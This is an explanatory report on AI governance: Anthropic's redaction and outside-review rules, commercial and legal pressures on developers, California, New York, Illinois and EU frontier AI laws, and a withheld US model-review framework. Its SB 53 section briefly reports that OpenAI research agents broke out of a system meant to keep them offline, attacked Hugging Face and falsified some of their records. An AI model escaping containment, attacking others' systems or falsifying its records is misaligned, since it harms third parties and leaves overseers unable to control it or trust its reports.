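Anthropic has the same problem with its rivals. It acknowledges in the policy that it often "will not have enough information" to know whether one of the conditions applies. Managers who are unsure have a financial reason to believe a rival is close, since that belief lets them release the model.

An evaluator that works at several companies, as METR does, might know the answer, but its confidentiality duties would normally prevent it from telling one company about another's models. A regulator that received every developer's test results in confidence could compare them, much as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board compared officials' claims about phone records with the classified files.

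Anthropic promises some explanation if it decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing. Its risk report must then describe how its models compare with its rivals' models and explain how the comparison affected the decision. But Anthropic can redact this material before publication.

### Redactions and outside review

The policy allows Anthropic to redact its risk reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve privacy. It does not limit redactions to these reasons. The February version did not require Anthropic to say where it had made redactions. By July the company had promised to disclose each redaction and try to give a brief reason, though it warned that many reasons would be very general.

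Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Redactions count as significant if they would prevent a reasonable safety researcher from judging whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Anthropic's chief executive, the employee responsible for the policy, the board and the trust can each decide alone that a report meets this test, which makes it harder for managers to avoid a review that the trustees want. Since April, the trustees have been able to request a review even when the test is not met.

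Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies like it. They receive a nearly complete report and have 30 days to comment publicly. They must keep confidential information secret, but they can say whether they think the redactions were justified and whether the missing material affected their disagreements with Anthropic. METR and Redwood had to negotiate for much less than this when they investigated OpenAI.

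Anthropic's employees can also compare the public and private versions of its risk reports. In February the company promised to give unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. By July it had narrowed that promise to at least 200 employees, with lightly redacted versions for the rest. Even so, a manager who wanted to mislead the public in a risk report would have to expect hundreds of colleagues to notice.

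### Commercial pressures and counterweights

Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the company raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November.

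Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion on buying and leasing computing power and other resources, with nearly $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could survive a short pause. A long one would be much harder, because the company needs years of rapid growth to meet these commitments.

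Competition adds to the pressure. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI. If that reading is right, Anthropic's business plan depends on building the kind of model that its policy treats as highly capable.

OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. A scholar told Fortune that if its unusual structure then put off investors, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to relax their conditions. The Foundation would have to notify the attorneys general before agreeing to weaken its own control, and the memorandum can end only if both sides consent in writing.

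Customers push companies toward both looser and stricter safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic adjusted its models after customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. Its filters would interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. This may well have been an improvement, since a filter that blocks doctors' ordinary questions does little for safety. But customers notice unnecessary refusals and rarely hear about attacks that filters prevented. A bank or hospital may also leave a supplier whose model breaks into other companies' systems, as OpenAI's did.

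Insurers could ask for confidential test results before agreeing to cover a developer, and charge more if the results were bad. A developer that lied to its insurer could lose its cover. But an insurer cares mainly about the claims it might have to pay, so it has little reason to worry about a disaster whose damage would far exceed the policy's limit.

Staff have more influence, because companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers. They can resign in protest, and Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But many employees own shares, and some at Anthropic could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. The people best placed to demand a long pause could therefore lose a lot of money if it happened.

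Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have less power than those of most listed companies. They cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so they cannot force the company to release a model. But they can sell their shares, and a falling price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by HeadTopics, thinks the real test will come when acting in the public interest becomes expensive.

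### When the law enforces a promise

A company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise by announcing that it is doing so. The same is true of promises in the White House accord, which is not legally binding. Courts and regulators can intervene mainly when a promise misled someone or when it appears in the company's charter, the document that sets out its purpose and powers.

**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

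The FTC could take a similar view of a developer that claimed to test every model for dangerous abilities but did not. But Anthropic announced its February change, so people who became customers afterwards could hardly say that the old promise had deceived them. Private citizens cannot sue under the federal act, but they can sue under state consumer laws, which often require them to show that the deception cost them money. Someone harmed by another person's use of a model would usually have no claim of this kind.

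**Securities law.** Investors can sue over false or misleading statements that affected a company's share price. Anthropic's listing greatly increased the number of people who might do so. If its prospectus contained an important false statement, those who bought shares in the offering do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them.

Judges usually find a statement like "we take safety seriously" too vague to support a lawsuit, but a specific claim like "we ran this test before release" can support one if it is false. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is a statement of intention, so investors would probably have to show that he did not mean it. They would also have to show that they had lost money, so they would have nothing to claim if Anthropic broke a safety promise and its share price rose.

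Securities law can also protect a careful company. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that it might delay or give up profitable opportunities for its public purpose, according to NDTV Profit. Shareholders who lost money because of such a delay could not easily claim they had not been warned. A stock market listing also gives the company's employees federal protection against retaliation if they report securities fraud, including to a supervisor.

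**Charter duties.** Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance profit, the interests of the people the company affects, and its stated purpose. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Before a listing, they need to own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. At Anthropic's offer price, that stake would have cost about $22 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a pension fund or a wealthy campaigner could now bring a case. Winning would still be hard, because courts accept almost any informed and reasonable decision by directors who have no personal interest in the outcome.

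OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, since they may not balance the mission against profit at all on questions of safety. The 2025 conditions are also stronger than Anthropic's policy because the attorneys general can enforce them in court. But the attorneys general would first need to find out about a breach, and members of the public cannot enforce the conditions.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, which gives them a reason to promise less in those documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with California and EU rules. Not For Private Gain notes that this framework omits a commitment in OpenAI's older policy to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of risk. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. However, SB 53's ban on misleading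 the public about catastrophic risks might still apply to claims in the companies' voluntary policies.

People who are neither customers nor shareholders have the fewest options, although a catastrophe could harm them just as badly. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. In federal court, such groups normally have to show that the defendant has injured them or is about to, which is difficult when the harm they fear is a future disaster.

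## State and EU laws that reach company secrets

People who are neither customers nor shareholders of an AI developer can do little in court to find out how dangerous its models are. Legislators can make the developer disclose information before anyone gets hurt, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have done so for the most powerful models. All four let developers withhold trade secrets from the public but differ in whether anyone else can see the withheld information.

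### Publishing a secret or confiding it

When a law compels a company to publish information, readers can check it and compare companies, but rivals and foreign spies can read it too. Publication also destroys a trade secret, so a state that demands too much detail may owe the company compensation, as the pesticide and tobacco cases showed.

Under confidential disclosure, a company gives the secret to an official or auditor who must not pass it on. The state can ask for more detail, and the company has a much weaker claim to compensation because the secret keeps its commercial value. But the public has to trust the official or auditor who reads it.

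Lawmakers can move information between public and confidential disclosure late in the process. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made developers publish their risk assessments of models that only their own staff use. Later amendments replaced this requirement with confidential summaries for a state agency and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

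### Four laws compared

The state laws share most of their wording, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common template. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties.

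The table compares the EU act with three enacted state laws: SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025); New York's RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026); and SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act) |
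|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk tests | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same as California, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | A summary of training data; companies that signed the EU's code of practice also publish summaries of safety documents where needed |
| What goes only to government | Incident reports; summaries of the risks of models used internally | The same | The same | Technical documents on request; incident reports; full safety documents from companies that signed the code |
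| What developers may redact | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | The same, including in the audit report | Trade secrets and other sensitive details in the public summaries |
| Who can challenge a redaction | The Attorney General, by suing over a document that breaks the rules | The same | The same; the auditor also sees the unredacted documents | The Commission, which can demand the full documents |
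| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | An outside firm each year, which the developer hires | The Commission can test models or appoint experts, but no yearly audit is required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |

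### What California learns

When a developer releases a model, SB 53 requires it to publish basic facts such as the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its tests for catastrophic risk and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

A model that only the company's staff use never triggers such a report. Instead, the developer sends a summary about these models to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model of this kind.

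Developers must also tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It is not clear that these rules covered the July attack, because nobody is known to have been hurt and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

The only category left covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents broke out of a system meant to keep them offline, and they falsified some of their records. But a company lawyer could dispute whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and whether their actions showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

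### New York's new office

New York assigns oversight of large AI developers to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and pay a share of the office's costs. They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They need the office's agreement to send their internal risk summaries less often than every three months.

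The office can also write rules, which may include requiring developers to send it their safety frameworks. The right to redact covers documents that a developer "publishes", so the office could arguably demand the full text in confidence. California's emergency office has no similar power to add reporting duties.

The New York legislature cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level before the law took effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 averaged about $5 million an hour, so a $3 million fine would equal less than 40 minutes of revenue. A lawsuit by the state would probably worry the company more, because it would bring bad publicity and demands for internal documents.

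### Auditors in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois is the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that date was meant to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. The final law dropped the audit requirement.

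The Illinois auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can make auditors read documents on its premises, restrict their copying and note-taking, and require them to keep what they learn confidential. Courts set similar limits when they let opposing lawyers inspect trade secrets in reading rooms.

The auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and list the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The state therefore sees no more of the report than the public does, at least at first. The law exempts any unredacted copy in the state's hands from public records requests, so the legislators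 may have expected officials to obtain the full version some other way, such as in a lawsuit.

The audit checks whether a company complies with the law and its own safety framework, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. It happens once a year, and a developer may release several models between audits.

The auditor must check the developer's redactions, because the requirements it audits include the rule that each redaction must be necessary. The developer can also redact the auditor's report, but it would struggle to claim that a finding of an unjustified redaction is a trade secret.

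The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. It does not define "financial interest", so Illinois officials may have to decide whether the term covers Accenture's planned investment alongside Anthropic, or the free credits that METR accepts from developers.

California's legislators have also considered regulating AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Neither bill, in that form, would have required developers to hire an auditor.

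### What the EU can demand

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, as California does under AB 2013. They must also keep technical documents on how they trained and tested a model and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the office.

A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that follow it send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of these models. They publish summaries only where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risk, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show another way that it meets its legal duties.

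Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. When it requests information, it must explain why, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or take it off the European market.

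These powers go far beyond those of the American states. California can punish a developer for breaking its promises, but the state's emergency office cannot require a developer to show it a test. The EU could also fine a company with $30 billion in annual revenue $900 million.

The Commission's powers are also limited. They took effect about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They apply mainly to models on the European market, so a developer could argue that they don't cover an unreleased research model. Officials and outside experts must also protect trade secrets and source code, and request only what they strictly need. They can therefore examine a developer's secrets without the public learning anything more.

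### Hattingh's two remedies

Hattingh warned in September 2025, when these state laws were still drafts, that they would let developers redact any trade secret, however important to safety, and would give nobody a clear way to test doubtful trade secret claims.

He thought the more important one was a public-interest exception. A developer could not use trade secrecy to hide information the public needed to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company was managing it. The developer could still remove details that would help someone build a weapon, and legislators could exempt model weights altogether.

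He also wanted a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send each redaction to the Attorney General with its reasons. If the Attorney General disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish a revised version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already let officials challenge trade secret claims, and members of the public can ask them to.

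California, New York and Illinois adopted neither proposal. In one respect, New York and Illinois moved further from what he wanted. The drafts he read would have let the states' attorneys general request unredacted safety frameworks, but the enacted laws do not.

The attorneys general still have some power, because a document with redactions that aren't "necessary" breaks the law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. A suspicious attorney general could probably demand the original during an investigation. But if the information proved to be a trade secret, the developer would win even if the public badly needed to know it.

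Employees' reports might raise the suspicion. Illinois's general whistleblower law protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Unlike SB 53, it does not limit this protection to particular jobs.

The EU has something close to Hattingh's review procedure, because the Commission can read the originals. No EU rule forces a developer to publish a trade secret that matters for safety.

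A public-interest exception would help less than Hattingh hopes if developers can avoid the need for redactions by writing vaguely. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" subjects such as testing, and asks only for summaries of the results. A company that writes "we test extensively for biological risks" has nothing to redact. Hattingh accepts that developers would keep a lot of freedom over what to include. New York's requirement to describe these subjects "in detail" may therefore do as much good as a stricter rule on redactions, if the new office enforces it.

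Adding the exception later would also be harder, because of the expectations that the present exemptions create.

### Why journalists cannot request the files

Freedom of information laws let anyone ask a government agency for its records. The agency must normally hand them over unless an exemption applies, and many of these laws exempt trade secrets. An official then has to decide which parts of a document are secret and release the rest.

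The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois exempt all incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. An agency can therefore refuse to release an incident report that contains no trade secret and would only embarrass the company. Illinois also exempts the auditors' notes and working papers if the state obtains them.

The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that these reports could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep some details private, especially while a company is still fixing a weakness that attackers could use, but a weaker reason to withhold a whole report years later. Classified documents carry a date or event for release, but none of the three state laws sets one for incident reports.

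Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for documents. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". This public-interest exception is the balancing test Hattingh wanted, but it applies only after someone has asked for a document. Requesters can challenge a refusal in the EU's courts, which have often let the Commission keep its investigation files closed.

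### Briefings without an intelligence committee

SB 53 restricts internal risk summaries to staff with "a specific need to know", which is close to the test for classified documents. An official who reads one of these summaries may, like a senator at a classified briefing, learn something alarming that they cannot tell the public. But the senator sits on a committee that can do more with the information.

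The Senate and House intelligence committees oversee almost everything the intelligence agencies do, and federal law requires the agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". Under SB 53, California's emergency office receives only the documents the statute lists, and it cannot summon a company's engineers or ask whether the company should be building a model at all. The EU's AI Office can ask many more questions, but they must relate to the duties in the AI Act.

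The AI Office is best placed on expertise, since it employs specialists and can consult a panel of independent scientists. The intelligence committees have permanent staff with clearances, who can spend years learning how an agency works. New York's financial regulators are used to examining reluctant companies, and the fees from developers could pay for technical staff. California's emergency office is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and SB 53 does not require it to hire AI specialists.

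**Duty to report.** When a committee learns a secret, some elected legislators know it, but under the state laws legislators usually receive only a yearly report with company names removed. These reports start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Officials may also send legislators individual incident reports but do not have to. There are so few large developers that officials will have trouble describing an incident in any detail without revealing which company was involved.

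The European Parliament can question the commissioner responsible for AI and can, by a two-thirds vote, force the whole Commission to resign. However, the AI Act gives members of the Parliament no right to read what developers have told the AI Office.

The intelligence committees knew about the NSA's phone records programme for years, which also shows that access does not guarantee action. But voters could at least ask a senator on the committee what he or she had done about it, whereas no elected representative has a routine right to see an AI company's risk summaries.

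### The industry's objections

Trade groups warned that the Illinois audits could expose sensitive systems and asked for national standards instead, while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

Every auditor who understands a company's safety systems adds to the risk of exposure, because a rival could hire that person or a spy could target them. The rules on reading documents at the developer's offices reduce this risk for audits, but they do not protect the summaries that developers send to state agencies. A collection of several companies' assessments of how their own models might go wrong would be a valuable target for hackers, and an emergency management agency may not protect it as well as the developers protect the originals. A state could avoid this by inspecting the most sensitive material at the company and keeping no copy.

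The complaint that state laws conflict is less convincing so far, because California, New York and Illinois use the same definitions and require safety frameworks to cover nearly the same subjects. A developer can write one framework for all three and report every incident within 72 hours. But the complaint will become stronger if New York's office writes its own detailed rules or other states create their own tests.

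Critics can also fairly say that the auditing industry is not ready. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for AI safety. Without agreed standards, two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and developers could choose the more lenient one. Auditors might also focus on what is easy to document, such as whether a manager signed a form, and overlook whether a test would have caught a dangerous model.

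These problems would justify starting with modest audits and changing the requirements as auditors gain experience. They are a poor reason to wait indefinitely, because few firms will train AI auditors until someone has to hire them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress may replace much of this with a federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Obernolte's office says the requirements, which include independent audits, would depend on the developer's size.

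The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that none of the three state laws gives officials. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones would be crimes. Congress would receive every order and a twice-yearly report on the use of the power, so legislators would learn about an emergency without waiting for an anonymised summary.

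This would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but it could be a problem if the Secretary refused to act.

In return, states could not impose new duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized", which presumably means that federal rules would replace them. For three years, a separate part of the same legislative package would override state laws on how companies build AI models, including AB 2013, the training data law that xAI is challenging.

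A single federal regulator could afford more expertise than three state offices, and companies would have one set of rules. But if the regulator were weak, no state could make up for it with stricter duties. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the bill's plan for outside safety reviews. OpenAI may sincerely want these reviews, and it would also benefit if they came with a ban on stricter state laws.

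In September the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. If Congress does not pass it before early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, along with the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Democrats have generally been more willing than the Trump administration to let states regulate AI developers, so more of these laws could follow before Congress decides whether to stop them.

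## The unpublished US framework for reviewing AI models

The US government reviews some AI models before their release, but it has not published the rules for these reviews. In August 2026 officials described the rules to a few large companies, and in October they refused to release the text to a nonprofit that had sued for it. By contrast, the laws that set out what Illinois auditors and the EU's AI Office may ask of a developer are public.

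### The cancelled signing and the June order

In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on the security of advanced AI. He called off the signing at the last minute, with technology executives already at the White House, and said he did not want the government to slow down innovation (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order*).

On 2 June he signed a revised version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the NSA and other agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government such a model up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to choose and that get early access to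 strengthen their defences. The order does not allow this part to be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

Accounts differ on how much the White House softened the plan. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes the earlier version as a mandatory 90-day review. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order: the White House cut the maximum review from 90 days to 30, when some in the industry had wanted 14, and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. BGR is unlikely to have missed a change from mandatory to voluntary review, so the May draft was probably voluntary too.

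Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered model, and that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part.

### How voluntary is it?

According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit against the government, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within ninety minutes. The complaint also states that nobody had used this export power to control access to an AI model before. At first, only trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and the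 government did not publish their names or explain how it had chosen them. It lifted all the controls on 30 June.

Protect Democracy also believes that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100. She thinks developers probably decided that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

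Critics on both the left and the right therefore doubt that the review is voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress uses nearly the same phrase, but it wants the executive branch to be able to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosures, review by judges and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Developers can decline to submit a model, but they saw in June how quickly the Commerce Department can act.

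### The August briefing

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Two days later, according to Protect Democracy, a White House official declined to tell reporters what was in it. The official said the government would not share information with everyone merely because it was unclassified.

On 4 August the White House invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies to a meeting about the framework. According to Semafor, officials told a handful of firms that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Uninvited companies might stay out of the review because they knew too little about it.

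Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who described the briefing to reporters. Nolan (2026) writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights outsiders cannot download) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national-security risk".

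Companies are to submit models that are as close to release as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's staff reportedly have limited access to it. This could reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before release. But it would probably not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face, because the research model behind most of that attack was not close to release.

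The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would therefore not cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. American firms that publish their weights avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even reveal that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In September Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". Customers could not tell from this whether officials had found a problem or asked OpenAI to change anything.

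### Thirty records, all withheld

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September and later that month agreed to narrow its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on behalf of all four that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. The table is based on Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the government's letter and list of documents.

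| Record | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages, dated 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order, seven pages, dated 24 May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | The privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
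| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages, dated 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. But the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy had said it was not asking for classified information. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the document later. The Obama administration's order on classification allows officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official directs it for each document. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, nobody without a security clearance should have seen the text at the briefing.

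A judge could settle the question. In freedom of information cases, the agency has to justify withholding a record, and the judge may read it in private, whereas no judge read the Air Force's report on the B-29 crash. But judges usually defer to agencies on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

Protect Democracy wants to know which law allows the government to run the review. Even if a judge ordered the agencies to release the draft order, the draft might not answer that question, because the President later signed a different version.

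### When each side keeps the other's secrets

A federal review combines trade secrecy with state secrecy. The developer supplies a model whose workings are a trade secret, and the NSA supplies a test whose questions and pass mark are classified. The June order provides for confidentiality and protection of the developer's intellectual property. It also lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers cannot publish classified results.

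If the NSA reviews a model and raises no objection, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was safe or the test was easy. If the NSA wants the developer to hold the model back, the developer may think the test was badly designed, but it cannot publish the questions to prove this, and officials cannot publish the details of the model that worried them. If a rival's model passed, outsiders cannot tell whether the rival had better safeguards or better connections.

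The list of trusted partners shows how hard it is for an outsider to get past both kinds of secrecy. The government says it drew the partners from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. It can therefore withhold the names as either business information or a security secret, even if a judge rejects the other ground. The partners gain early access to tools that can find weaknesses in their own software, and competitors that were left out cannot learn why.

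Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has worked as a White House lawyer, described a related problem in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*. National security agencies already work in secret, so the public struggles to check whether they act lawfully and competently. When they also rely on AI, even the officials using a system may not understand why it recommended a particular target or suspect. Congress, the courts and the agencies' own lawyers then find it harder to question the decision, because those officials cannot fully explain it.

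Her argument fits part of the federal review, in which the NSA reaches a classified judgment about a model whose developer cannot fully explain its behaviour. Agencies may also use the models they review. Three days after the June order, the President told national security officials to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review gives agencies time to look for offensive as well as defensive uses. An NSA tester who finds that a model is very good at breaking into computers may have found both a danger and a useful tool, and the public cannot see which mattered more to the decision.

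But Deeks wrote about AI that the government uses in secret. Researchers anywhere can test a model once a company has released it, whereas they cannot test a secret targeting system. They might well find the same weakness that the NSA found, but they would still not know whether officials had known about it and let the release go ahead. The review also involves the developer's commercial secrets, which fall outside her two boxes, and a developer may welcome a classified process that keeps its bad results hidden.

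### The case for secrecy and the replies

The best argument for keeping the framework private, according to The Next Web, is that publishing it would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check. A foreign hacking group might learn, for example, that officials test whether a model can find flaws in banking software but not in hospital equipment. A developer that knew the exact pass mark could also train its model to score just below it. The White House has offered a narrower reason, that national security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

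That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker one for hiding who runs the review, how long it lasts and what a company can do if it disagrees. In September more than 25 groups asked the White House to publish the framework. They included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right and Public Citizen and Free Press on the left. They argued that secrecy would help the largest developers, because smaller ones would have to guess what the government wanted.

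The companies that attended the briefing are the ones most able to game the review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which helped lead the letter, wrote in August, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

De Mooy suggests reviewing AI models the way the government has for decades controlled exports of encryption and powerful computers. It has published numerical thresholds for these products, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor. Companies could work out whether the rules applied to them, while the methods officials used to assess a product stayed classified. Under her proposal, a public threshold would determine which AI models need a review, and the test for judging them would be secret.

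The comparison is imperfect because an AI model's specifications don't show how well it can hack. The nearest public number is the amount of computing used in training, which California, New York, Illinois and the EU already use. De Mooy accepts that this is a rough guide. A developer can stay just under the limit, more efficient methods can produce the same ability with less computing, and further training can make a model more dangerous with little additional computing. A public threshold would therefore need regular updates, and officials would need a way to call in a model that fell below it.

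She also lists steps the government could take without revealing anything about its tests or helping hackers. It could publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended, and announce promptly when it restricted a model. It could give developers written reasons and a right of appeal. If 30 days passed without a decision, the company could go ahead unless officials named a law that let them stop it.

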